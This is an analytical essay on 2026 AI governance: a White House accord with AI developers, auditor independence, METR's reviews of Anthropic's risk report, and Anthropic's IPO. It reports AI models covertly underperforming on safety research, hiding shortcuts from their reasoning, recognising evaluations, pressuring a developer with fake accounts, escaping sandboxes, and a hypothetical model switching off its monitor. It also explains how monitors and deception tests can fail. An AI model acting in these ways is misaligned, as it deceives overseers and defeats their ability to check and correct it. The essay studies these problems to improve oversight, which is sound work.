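The accord lists alignment alongside capabilities as a property of a model that the company should monitor, whereas alignment researchers treat it as a problem to solve. Staff monitor a property like this so that they can act when it leaves a safe range, but there is no agreed way to measure alignment.

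Suppose one of a developer's controls is a program that reads a model's written reasoning and alerts staff when the model plans to deceive them. An auditor can easily confirm that the program was running on sixty sampled days. To measure how well it works, she could plant 200 examples of deceptive reasoning in the logs. If the program flags 150 of them, it catches about 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 69% to 81%. That figure would be useful to the board committee, but it covers only the kinds of deception she planted. If those kinds make up half of the model's actual deception and the program misses all the other kinds, it catches only about 38% overall, and planting more examples of the same kinds would not reveal this.

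None of the four layers includes research into better measurement tools or into making models better aligned. The duty to fix problems may lead companies to do some of that research. OpenAI, for example, responded to its September escape partly with further alignment work, but another company could probably meet the same duty by strengthening the sandbox without changing the model.

### What changed since 2023

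The Biden White House obtained an earlier set of promises in 2023. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the July signatories, and Nvidia among the eight more that signed in September. Of the six companies that signed in 2026, only xAI had not signed in 2023.

Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the accord, although both made the 2023 promises and have published frontier safety frameworks. No Chinese developer signed the accord.

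The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments, which compare with the accord as follows.

| Subject | July 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Generative models more powerful than any already released | Frontier models that a company trains or deploys |
| Looking for dangers | Internal and external red-teaming of new models | Controls that monitor capabilities and alignment |
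| Research | Work on red-teaming methods and on risks to society, such as bias | Not in any of the four layers |
| Security of model weights | Limits on access, and defences against hackers and insiders | Not a separate layer |
| Sharing information | With other companies and governments, about dangers and attempts to evade safeguards | Regular meetings among the companies on standards and best practices |
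| Outside scrutiny | Ways for outsiders to find and report weaknesses | An independent auditor or evaluator |
| Informing the public | Reports on what systems can and cannot do, and marks on AI-generated content | Reports to a board committee |
| Public benefit | AI systems for major problems such as disease and climate change | Not in any of the four layers |
| Responsibility inside the company | No named body | An internal team and a board committee |
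| Relation to law | In effect until regulation covers the same issues | Law may follow, but the companies commit regardless |

The emphasis has moved from finding out what a model can do to monitoring it permanently. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, in the version for the September 2023 signatories, described model testing as an open area of scientific inquiry and committed companies to advancing it. The accord makes sense only if companies can already measure what they are supposed to control, which is largely true of hacking ability but mostly untrue of alignment.

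The accord covers training as well as deployment, which is a clear improvement on the 2023 red-teaming promise. That promise applied to major public releases, so it did not cover unreleased prototypes like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

According to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the companies promised in 2023 to report publicly on their systems' capabilities and limitations, but under the accord the reports go to directors. SB 53 now makes large developers publish some of the same information, so the public loses less than it would have three years ago. The 2023 promise on model weights was also more specific than anything in the accord. The companies agreed to restrict access to unreleased weights to people who needed it for their jobs, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance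 Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023).

Other weaknesses remain. Neither document states how dangerous a model must be before a company stops work on it, and neither includes a penalty. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the pledges did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The accord does require an auditor, but it does not specify who that should be.

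The companies' record on the 2023 promises was mixed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored sixteen companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored 83%, but the average was a little over half, and the average for protecting model weights was 17%. A company that protected its weights well but didn't disclose how would have scored badly, so these figures probably understate what companies did. They also show how little outsiders could confirm two years after the promises.

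### A month's look before release

The accord does not include government testing, which is covered by a separate executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under that order, developers can voluntarily submit their most advanced models for federal review before release. The National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough to qualify, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

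An earlier draft of Trump's AI executive order called for 90 days of access. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the final order calls for only a month. Trump had cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May because he disliked the earlier text and, as Fortune (2026) reported, did not want anything to hinder America's lead over China.

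A month may be enough for government hackers to find out whether a model can break into a power company's network, but it is too short for a serious laboratory study of whether the model helps novices make a pathogen. Anthropic has found that even long studies can be inconclusive. A review before release also would not cover a model that the developer only uses internally.

The order creates no licensing or approval requirement, according to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, but the Center for American Progress called the result a "de facto licensing system" in August. That description would be fair if developers felt unable to refuse a review or to release a model that had done badly in one. Outsiders have had trouble judging whether they do, because the government kept the detailed review framework private. Officials discussed it with developers on 4 August,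 and SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported no plan to publish the details. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group of advocates asked Trump on 9 September to release the framework.

Federal reviewers have one advantage over the auditors in the accord, since the developer does not pay them. If the government published what it tests for and how often it finds serious problems, even without naming models, outsiders could begin to judge whether the reviews work.

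### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the six companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies, with SpaceX in place of xAI, which SpaceX now owns.

By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

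These steps come in an odd order. Each company hires its auditor up to a month before it has standards to be audited against, and those standards are its own. The board committee might meet on the day the standards take effect, when there would be almost no compliance to review. Managers may also choose the auditor before the committee meant to oversee the audit has met to discuss it.

The internal team's job also seems to have changed. In September it was to check the controls, but by December it was to monitor model safety, which is itself a control. If the same people do both, they will be checking their own work.

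As Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. At the release interval that Gomez and colleagues estimated, an auditor who took a year might report on a model the developer had already replaced three times. A company could meet all five commitments on time without anyone completing an audit. No appointment under the accord appears to have become public by 6 December.

These deadlines are still useful, although Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding". On 1 January, anyone can ask each company to name its auditor, and a refusal would be informative.

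### Who counts as independent

The phrase "auditor or evaluator" could cover very different organisations. An accounting firm could trace a decision through a company's records to find out who approved a release and what they had read. A specialist in testing models could find out whether the evidence they read was sound. A developer that wanted an easy audit could hire an accounting firm and limit it to paperwork. A better audit would use both kinds of auditor, as Gomez and colleagues suggest for internal audit.

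Much of the published advice on the accord comes from firms that sell audits. Desai, in an article that Fortune headlined "the giant loophole in the White House AI deal", asks who audits the AI auditors. It is the right question, although her firm would probably benefit from a rule requiring accreditation. Smith, Link and colleagues (2026), in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, encourage directors to oversee AI more actively. They write for the accounting firm EY, which sells both audits and consulting.

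The accord has no independent fund for audits, so the developer will presumably pay. Suppose an audit firm expects $30 million in future profit from a client, and a damaging report would raise the chance of losing that client by 50 percentage points. Writing the report costs the firm $15 million on average. If it keeps quiet and the problem later becomes public, it loses $100 million in lawsuits and other business. Keeping quiet is then the more profitable choice whenever the chance of exposure is below 15%. In general, silence pays when

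r × K < d × V

where r is the chance of exposure, K is the cost of exposure to the auditor, d is the added chance of losing the client, and V is what the client is worth. Most auditors would not bury a finding they were sure of. The incentive matters more in borderline cases, when someone has to decide whether a weak test is a "serious deficiency" or an "opportunity for improvement", and in AI most cases are likely to be borderline.

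Whoever sets the scope of an audit can make it nearly ineffective. An audit of "released models" would exclude research prototypes, and one that checks whether staff followed a policy would not assess whether the policy was sensible. The accord calls for an assessment of whether controls are working, which is a demanding standard if the auditor can apply it. But the accord does not guarantee access to model weights, training data or internal messages, and the company drafts the contract.

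The auditor's reports go to the board committee, and nobody is required to publish them. A manufacturer buying an AI agent to handle invoices would not see them, nor would an insurer or a rival developer. A company could announce that it had passed an independent audit without revealing that the auditor had seen only two of its models. At a minimum, the public should get the auditor's name, the scope and period of the audit, the overall conclusion, and a list of anything the company refused to show. This information would be of little use to an attacker.

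### Financial audits before and after Sarbanes-Oxley

American financial auditing had a similar independence problem until the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from the company in 2000 for auditing and $27 million for other services, mainly consulting. Accounting firms mostly reviewed one another's work, under a system their profession ran. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002.

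| | Financial audits before 2002 | Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act | AI audits under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Often managers, in practice | Independent directors on the audit committee | The company |
| Consulting for the same client | Mostly allowed | Mostly banned | No rule |
| Who inspects the auditor | Other accounting firms | A board with legal powers to inspect, fine and bar | Nobody |
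| What the auditor checks against | Shared accounting standards | Shared accounting standards | The company's own standards, at least at first |
| Who sees the auditor's opinion | The public | The public | The board committee |
| Executives' personal liability | General fraud law | Up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying false accounts | None from the accord |

The reforms changed every term in the inequality. An angry chief executive finds it harder to fire an auditor chosen by independent directors, which lowers d. The ban on most consulting lowers V, and would have cut Andersen's income from Enron by about half. Inspections raise r because inspectors may find a bad audit before a scandal exposes it, and their power to fine and bar auditors raises K.

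The accord includes a version of the audit committee but little else from that reform. In some respects it is weaker than the system that failed at Enron, where auditors had to publish an opinion and apply accounting standards that Enron had not written.

Sarbanes-Oxley alone did not make audits reliable. In 2023 the inspection board found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits it reviewed. The inspectors choose many cases because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Investors know about the problem because the board has the power to inspect audits. Nobody has that power over AI audits, so nobody could find out if 46% of them were inadequate.

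An inspection board for AI auditors could follow the same model, funded by fees from developers, but it would struggle with the lack of shared standards. Accountants have had decades to agree on how to record a factory's value, even if they can disagree about what that value is. An AI inspector would need a view of what a strong deception test looks like before criticising an auditor for accepting a weak one.

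### The case for the accord

The companies signed the accord quickly, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. By comparison, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act took almost eight months after Enron's bankruptcy, and the EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption. Congress was not close to producing an alternative. According to Duball's report, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, House Speaker Mike Johnson thought that technological change had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete, and agreement remained "elusive".

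Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. An early law might also have locked in the wrong controls, since few legislators in May 2026 would have thought to ban message boards for agents.

The accord's most important achievement is that rivals agreed to it. A developer that spends two extra weeks checking its controls may lose customers to one that does not. If all six developers take the same two weeks, none falls behind the others. This partly addresses Anthropic's complaint that a careful company cannot act alone, though customers can still go to Microsoft, Amazon or a Chinese developer.

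The agreement would be much stronger if each company could see whether the others were keeping to it. One of Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay a model depends on strong evidence about its competitors' safety. Audit reports might supply that evidence, but not if only each company's own directors see them. Publishing the auditors' conclusions could bring that promise into effect with very little extra effort.

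Companies in the wider Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came closer to sharing such information. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it on 9 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promised to alert one another to serious incidents, which goes further than the accord's meetings on best practices. But they promised outside testing only "where appropriate" and set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents, Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, and Google and Meta signed only the accord. The American and Chinese governments did not join the Paris Call. A developer can thus choose which promises to make, and no single agreement covers all the leading companies.

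The accord could also lead to law. Its text allows that legislation may eventually make sense, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start". The safety frameworks are a good precedent, since they began as voluntary documents in 2023 and became compulsory for large developers in California in 2026. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees a path toward self-regulation and calls the accord a positive step in many ways, but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

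States might act sooner than Congress. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi et al. (2026) expect California's implementation of SB 53 to affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. If California required large developers to publish the results of their outside audits, it could make part of a federal promise binding under state law.

### No penalty and no power to stop a release

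Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Duball found no mechanism for enforcing the accord.

Trump also told reporters that it was very hard for somebody to come in and "get into these models" because they are so complex. The accord requires an outside auditor to do roughly that. If Trump is right, the companies will need to give auditors a great deal of access and time, which the accord doesn't guarantee.

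Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society and does not sell audits, told NPR that reducing the risks would take "robust legal liability", regulation and a change in the race between developers. The insurance example supports him on liability, because a safety programme that lost the developer money before the accord would lose just as much after it. The developer's directors might learn of the danger from an audit, and some would act despite the financial loss because they do not want to be responsible for mass deaths.

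Other laws might punish a broken promise. A developer that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor could be sued for misleading its customers, and California's attorney general has already used the state's unfair competition law against OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission usually handles deceptive business claims, but Duball noticed that Trump left it out when he named the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI. Private parties can also sue. Duball reports a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, in which the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company. Such suits can compensate people for past harm, but they will seldom come in time to prevent a disaster.

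The accord also gives nobody outside the company the power to halt a release, and it does not clearly give that power to the auditor or the board committee. On 1 February 2027, the hypothetical developer discovers that its new model used an administrator's password to switch off its monitor. Its board committee held its first meeting the day before, in time for the deadline, and the December commitments do not mention a second. The auditor is still negotiating access. The internal team confirms that engineers have changed the password and restarted the monitor, which counts as fixing the problem. The developer puts the model on sale on 1 March as planned, without breaking any promise it made at the White House.

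## METR's outside review of Anthropic's misalignment claim

Three weeks after the signing at the White House, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and its review is the closest thing so far to an external audit of catastrophic risk. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

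### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, describes the company's models as of 15 July. Its section on misalignment mostly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat stronger model that Anthropic calls Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, but its staff used both models heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic's claim about misalignment therefore covers dangers that arise inside the company.

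Anthropic's risk rating has risen. In 2025 it called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 very low but not negligible. In April 2026 it judged the risk from the newer Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that anyone has strictly defined the difference between "very low", "low" and "medium". One reader could take "low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000, and both could agree with Anthropic.

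Anthropic defines the risk as the catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned behaviour after safeguards have stopped what they can. It divides misalignment into three kinds and, for each kind, breaks the risk into three factors:

chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
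|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | Yes | Low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, in many situations | Very unlikely | No separate claim | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and severe, only in certain situations | No separate claim | Low, but with less confidence | Likely |

The list of possible disasters has eight entries, including a model holding back effort on safety research, hiding weaknesses in code for a later model to use, corrupting the data that trains its successors, and copying itself to outside computers. Anthropic argues that the list covers the danger well enough, and that the risk of somebody deliberately building a misaligned model is low. The list leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy code. Mowshowitz objects that much of the damage in OpenAI's summer incidents was incidental, so a list of intentional sabotage may miss the more likely kind of accident.

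Most of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan and act against the company without leaving signs. In Anthropic's tests, the models were poor at reasoning without writing it down, at keeping things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at choosing when to misbehave. If they really are poor at these things, finding no signs of sabotage is good evidence that there was none. Similarly, the manufacturer's accounts manager can trust a clean payment log more if she knows that the agent cannot edit it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the claim about covert capabilities were false.

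Anthropic also cites its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to be misaligned, a review of how it trained its current models, and its alignment assessment, a set of tests for bad behaviour. It thought these arguments probably supported a rating of "very low" but chose "low" because it was uncertain about them. The limitations it lists include stronger covert capabilities than it believes, sudden changes as models grow, and evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Mowshowitz thought "medium" might be more accurate. He had expected stronger arguments, and reading these made him slightly less confident that the risk was low.

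### What METR could see and what it concluded

For their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call the review "relatively lightweight". METR had received more material for its earlier reviews. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered much less capable models, drew on redacted and unredacted drafts, Anthropic's internal review, written answers and interviews.

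Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments, but none to its conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, though a veto can influence reviewers even if nobody uses it. A listed company has no such right over its auditor's opinion on its accounts.

METR agreed that the risk was low but found Anthropic's case for that rating inadequate. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. An accountant might likewise believe that a company was solvent but refuse to sign its accounts because it could not produce the evidence, which is called a disclaimer of opinion. AI evaluators have no agreed equivalent, so a headline could accurately report either that METR affirmed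 the rating or that it found the evidence inadequate.

Anthropic left some examples out of the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An insurer or legislator who read only the public version would have formed too favourable a view. METR could correct the general impression, but readers still cannot judge how serious the examples were. Anthropic may have good reasons for withholding them, since a precise account of a monitor's weaknesses could help somebody evade it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mentions a redacted incident among the things outsiders would need to see. It also notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded an outside review of the report but had not done so.

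METR's review appeared 97 days after the date the risk report describes. Gomez and colleagues estimated about 110 days between major model releases, so by the time outsiders could read the review, the models it covered were nearly a generation old.

Anthropic now gives METR much more access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October it had begun letting six METR staff use almost the same internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors. The six also received company hardware and office space, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

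METR's next review covered a different part of the same risk report and used non-public data from Anthropic. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk in July had been low. But METR considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had said they had not, and its remaining promises to delay a model depend partly on that threshold.

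METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February version of the report did not adequately support its conclusion, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's November challenge was more useful because METR could offer its own view of the facts as well as criticise Anthropic's argument.

The public could check less of it, however. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted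 in several ways, so letting other experts see it would have been especially useful.

### Why the reassurance weakens as models improve

METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic would hold even if the models were badly misaligned. Let m be the chance that a model has undetected severe misalignment, and k the chance that such a model would manage to cause a catastrophe. The risk is m × k. If k is 1 in 10,000, the risk cannot be higher than that, even if the model is certain to be misaligned. If a model is weak enough, k is so small that the risk is low whatever the value of m.

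A later model might have a k of 1 in 10. To keep the total risk at 1 in 10,000, the developer would now have to show that m was at most 1 in 1,000. Suppose it starts from a 10% chance of hidden misalignment and runs a test that catches misaligned models with probability s and never accuses an aligned one. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to

m × (1 − s) / (1 − m × s)

With a test that catches 90% of misaligned models, the result is about 1.1%, eleven times the target of 1 in 1,000. Reaching that target would take a test that catches about 99.1%. To establish at 95% confidence that a test was that good, researchers would have to deliberately build about 330 misaligned models and catch every one. Those models would also have to resemble the ones that ordinary training produces by accident, and nobody knows how to guarantee that. These probabilities are illustrative,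 but they show how much more a developer has to prove once it can no longer rely on its models being weak.

Evaluation awareness makes the problem worse. If a misaligned model usually recognises the test and behaves well, s might be only 5%. A pass would then lower the chance of misalignment from 10% to 9.5%, which hardly justifies running the test. In its March review of an earlier sabotage report, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly on this point, arguing that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment.

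A disagreement between Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how hard it is to tell good behaviour from test awareness. AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how, in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the models were better trained or knew that they were being evaluated. Better training would mean that m has fallen, while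 awareness would mean that s has fallen and m may be unchanged.

AISI disclosed the incident ten days before Anthropic published its risk report, but Anthropic didn't publish its alignment assessment of the incident until 23 October, three days after METR's review. So METR gave its opinion on Mythos 5 before Anthropic had publicly explained some of the model's worst known behaviour.

Measuring k is also becoming harder. Axios quotes Anthropic as "less confident in this assessment" of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. One newer test asks models to diagnose problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, and Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. The test can still show a limit because scores are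 well below the maximum, but at this rate they may not stay there for long. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also found that, across the public models METR had tested, the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

METR's October judgment was reasonable for the July models, but it gives little reason for confidence in a more capable successor. An opinion that relies on the models' limited capabilities therefore needs an expiry date.

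### An auditor who cannot count the inventory

Financial auditors once faced a simpler version of this problem. In the 1930s, the American drug company McKesson & Robbins reported about $10 million of inventory that did not exist. Its auditors had examined the paperwork, which the fraudsters had forged, but had not inspected the goods. After the fraud came to light, the accounting profession made it standard for auditors to observe inventory counts.

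Inspection is not always enough, either. In 1963, a New Jersey company called Allied Crude Vegetable Oil was borrowing against tanks that supposedly held soybean oil. Inspectors took samples, but many tanks contained mostly water with a layer of oil floating on top, so the inspectors needed a way to measure the contents of the whole tank.

An auditor checking a model for misalignment has the same need. She can examine the model's work, written reasoning and behavioural test scores, but in 2026 alignment researchers found problems with all three.

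OpenAI found that a model's work can understate its ability. Its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research. OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, described as safety research in one version and capabilities research in the other, and published the results in November as *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version, and did not disclose that it was doing worse work. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap.

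The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. But its monitors mostly missed the covert refusals. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

An auditor who saw only the safety tasks would have recorded 10% and might have concluded that the model could do no better. This affects METR's reasoning too, because judging a model too weak to cause a catastrophe depends on it having tried its best in the tests. Holding back on safety research is on Anthropic's list of dangers, and OpenAI has now seen a mild form of it in a frontier model. Astra's behaviour is not evidence that Claude does the same.

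A model's written reasoning can also mislead. In October, Google described a training run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had taught the model to stop discussing some of its shortcuts. An auditor who counted only the shortcuts discussed in the reasoning would have seen a large improvement, even though the training had made that reasoning less reliable as evidence.

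Google gave the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. An auditor could ask any developer whether its training had penalised this, and should trust the reasoning less if it had. The answer matters for Anthropic because its case that its models lack covert capabilities depends partly on their reasoning being informative. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's report discloses that grading pressure had also reached its models' reasoning.

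Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several kinds of training on older Claude models and measured how often the models then misbehaved in a set of fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits. If an auditor uses a test that the developer has trained for, she learns little from a good score about how the model behaves elsewhere.

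In the same experiments, training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice on a dilemma is very different from facing one. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. Some good behaviour can evidently carry over to new situations. In December, however, Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in a priorities update by Jack Lindsey that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

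Anthropic argues in its risk report that it probably has not trained its models to fit its alignment assessment. Mowshowitz is less sure, because developers know what they will measure and may subtly train towards it. He notes that Claude, which Anthropic asked to review the risk assessment, raised the same concern.

All three results came from developers studying their own models, and each suggests a way to improve audits. An auditor could give a model the same task under different descriptions, compare its actions with what it wrote, and keep some tests secret from the people who train it. None of these methods would catch every misaligned model. An auditor with an accounting background probably wouldn't have invented them.

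### What auditors can check now

Supporters of outside audits can reply that auditors can do much of their work without a solution to alignment. They can check whether an AI developer gave evaluators the access they were promised, whether its safety team has enough staff to read its alerts, whether it followed up on incidents, and whether its public statements match its internal records.

Preparing for METR's review helped Anthropic find an incident it had missed. After OpenAI's breach in July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while gathering material for METR, staff discovered that the search had missed some transcripts. These contained a fourth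 case, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

Preparing for outside scrutiny exposed dangerous behaviour that Anthropic had overlooked, which led it to widen its search. That counts against the claim that audits reveal only whether a company followed procedure. But the evidence was already in Anthropic's files, and the model had not succeeded in hiding it. Mowshowitz points out that the incidents also weaken Anthropic's assurance that it would notice serious misbehaviour, because it found the first three only after another company's breach prompted it to look.

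METR's finding about the withheld examples is also a check on the honesty of Anthropic's reporting. Jurkovic and colleagues could see that the internal evidence gave a worse impression of the monitoring than the public evidence did, without having to measure Claude's alignment. Rein and Kaufman (2026) showed in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that outsiders with deep access can also find weaknesses in a company's monitoring of its internal agents.

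The value of these checks depends on the auditor's independence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, while a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. He also thinks METR has too few staff, and he quotes its own disclosure that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The point about authority is more serious, because a small team with a legal right to stay could do more than a much larger one that depends on an invitation. Nothing in the October review suggests that METR went easy on Anthropic, but a future reviewer might be more lenient.

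In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, values outside evaluation but thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies' claims about loss of control are often too vague to prove or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape control. She would rather have outside investigators work like scientists, testing ideas about the risk and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Other developers could then copy the safety practices that work, outside scientists could join the debate about standards, and everyone could see which evaluators do good work.

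Anthropic's redactions in November show an obstacle to outside review. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to leave out some commercial secrets. But if the best evidence about a model's risks also shows competitors how to build one faster, the company has both safety and business reasons to hide it. An auditor could help by reporting how much of each redaction she thought was necessary.

An auditor would still face disagreements that no company record can settle. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a critic who says Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The company later retreated from the statement, and Amodei accepted that it could have handled the matter better. An auditor can confirm the misconfiguration, because the test environments had internet access when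 they were supposed to have none. To judge what the incidents reveal about the model's goals, she would need to know why the model broke into a real company's systems once it was online.

The same would be true at the hypothetical developer whose model switched off its monitor in February 2027. Within a few days, an embedded evaluator could establish how long the monitor had been off, who knew about it, and whether the developer had reported it honestly to the EU's AI Office. If the developer then retrained the model and it left the monitor alone in every test, she could certify that the tests took place and the results were genuine, but she could not yet tell whether the model had stopped interfering with monitors or had learned to recognise the tests.

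## Anthropic's public offering and the duties of directors and shareholders

A developer's directors have to decide whether to release a model even when an evaluator cannot tell whether it has become safer or has learned to recognise the tests. Anthropic's directors now make that decision for a listed company. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and priced its shares at $83 on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). When the sale closed two days later, Anthropic and a few existing holders had sold 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion.

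At that price, the company was worth roughly $1.4 trillion, up from $965 billion in May. Corporate law governs what the company and its directors owe to the people who bought those shares, but most of the people an AI disaster could kill don't own any.

### What a warning in a prospectus does

American securities rules require a company to describe the main risks of investing in its shares, known as risk factors. Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern Anthropic says people inside the company share. Anthropic also warns that it may become less able to measure how aligned its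 models are, and that the whole insurance industry may be too small to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

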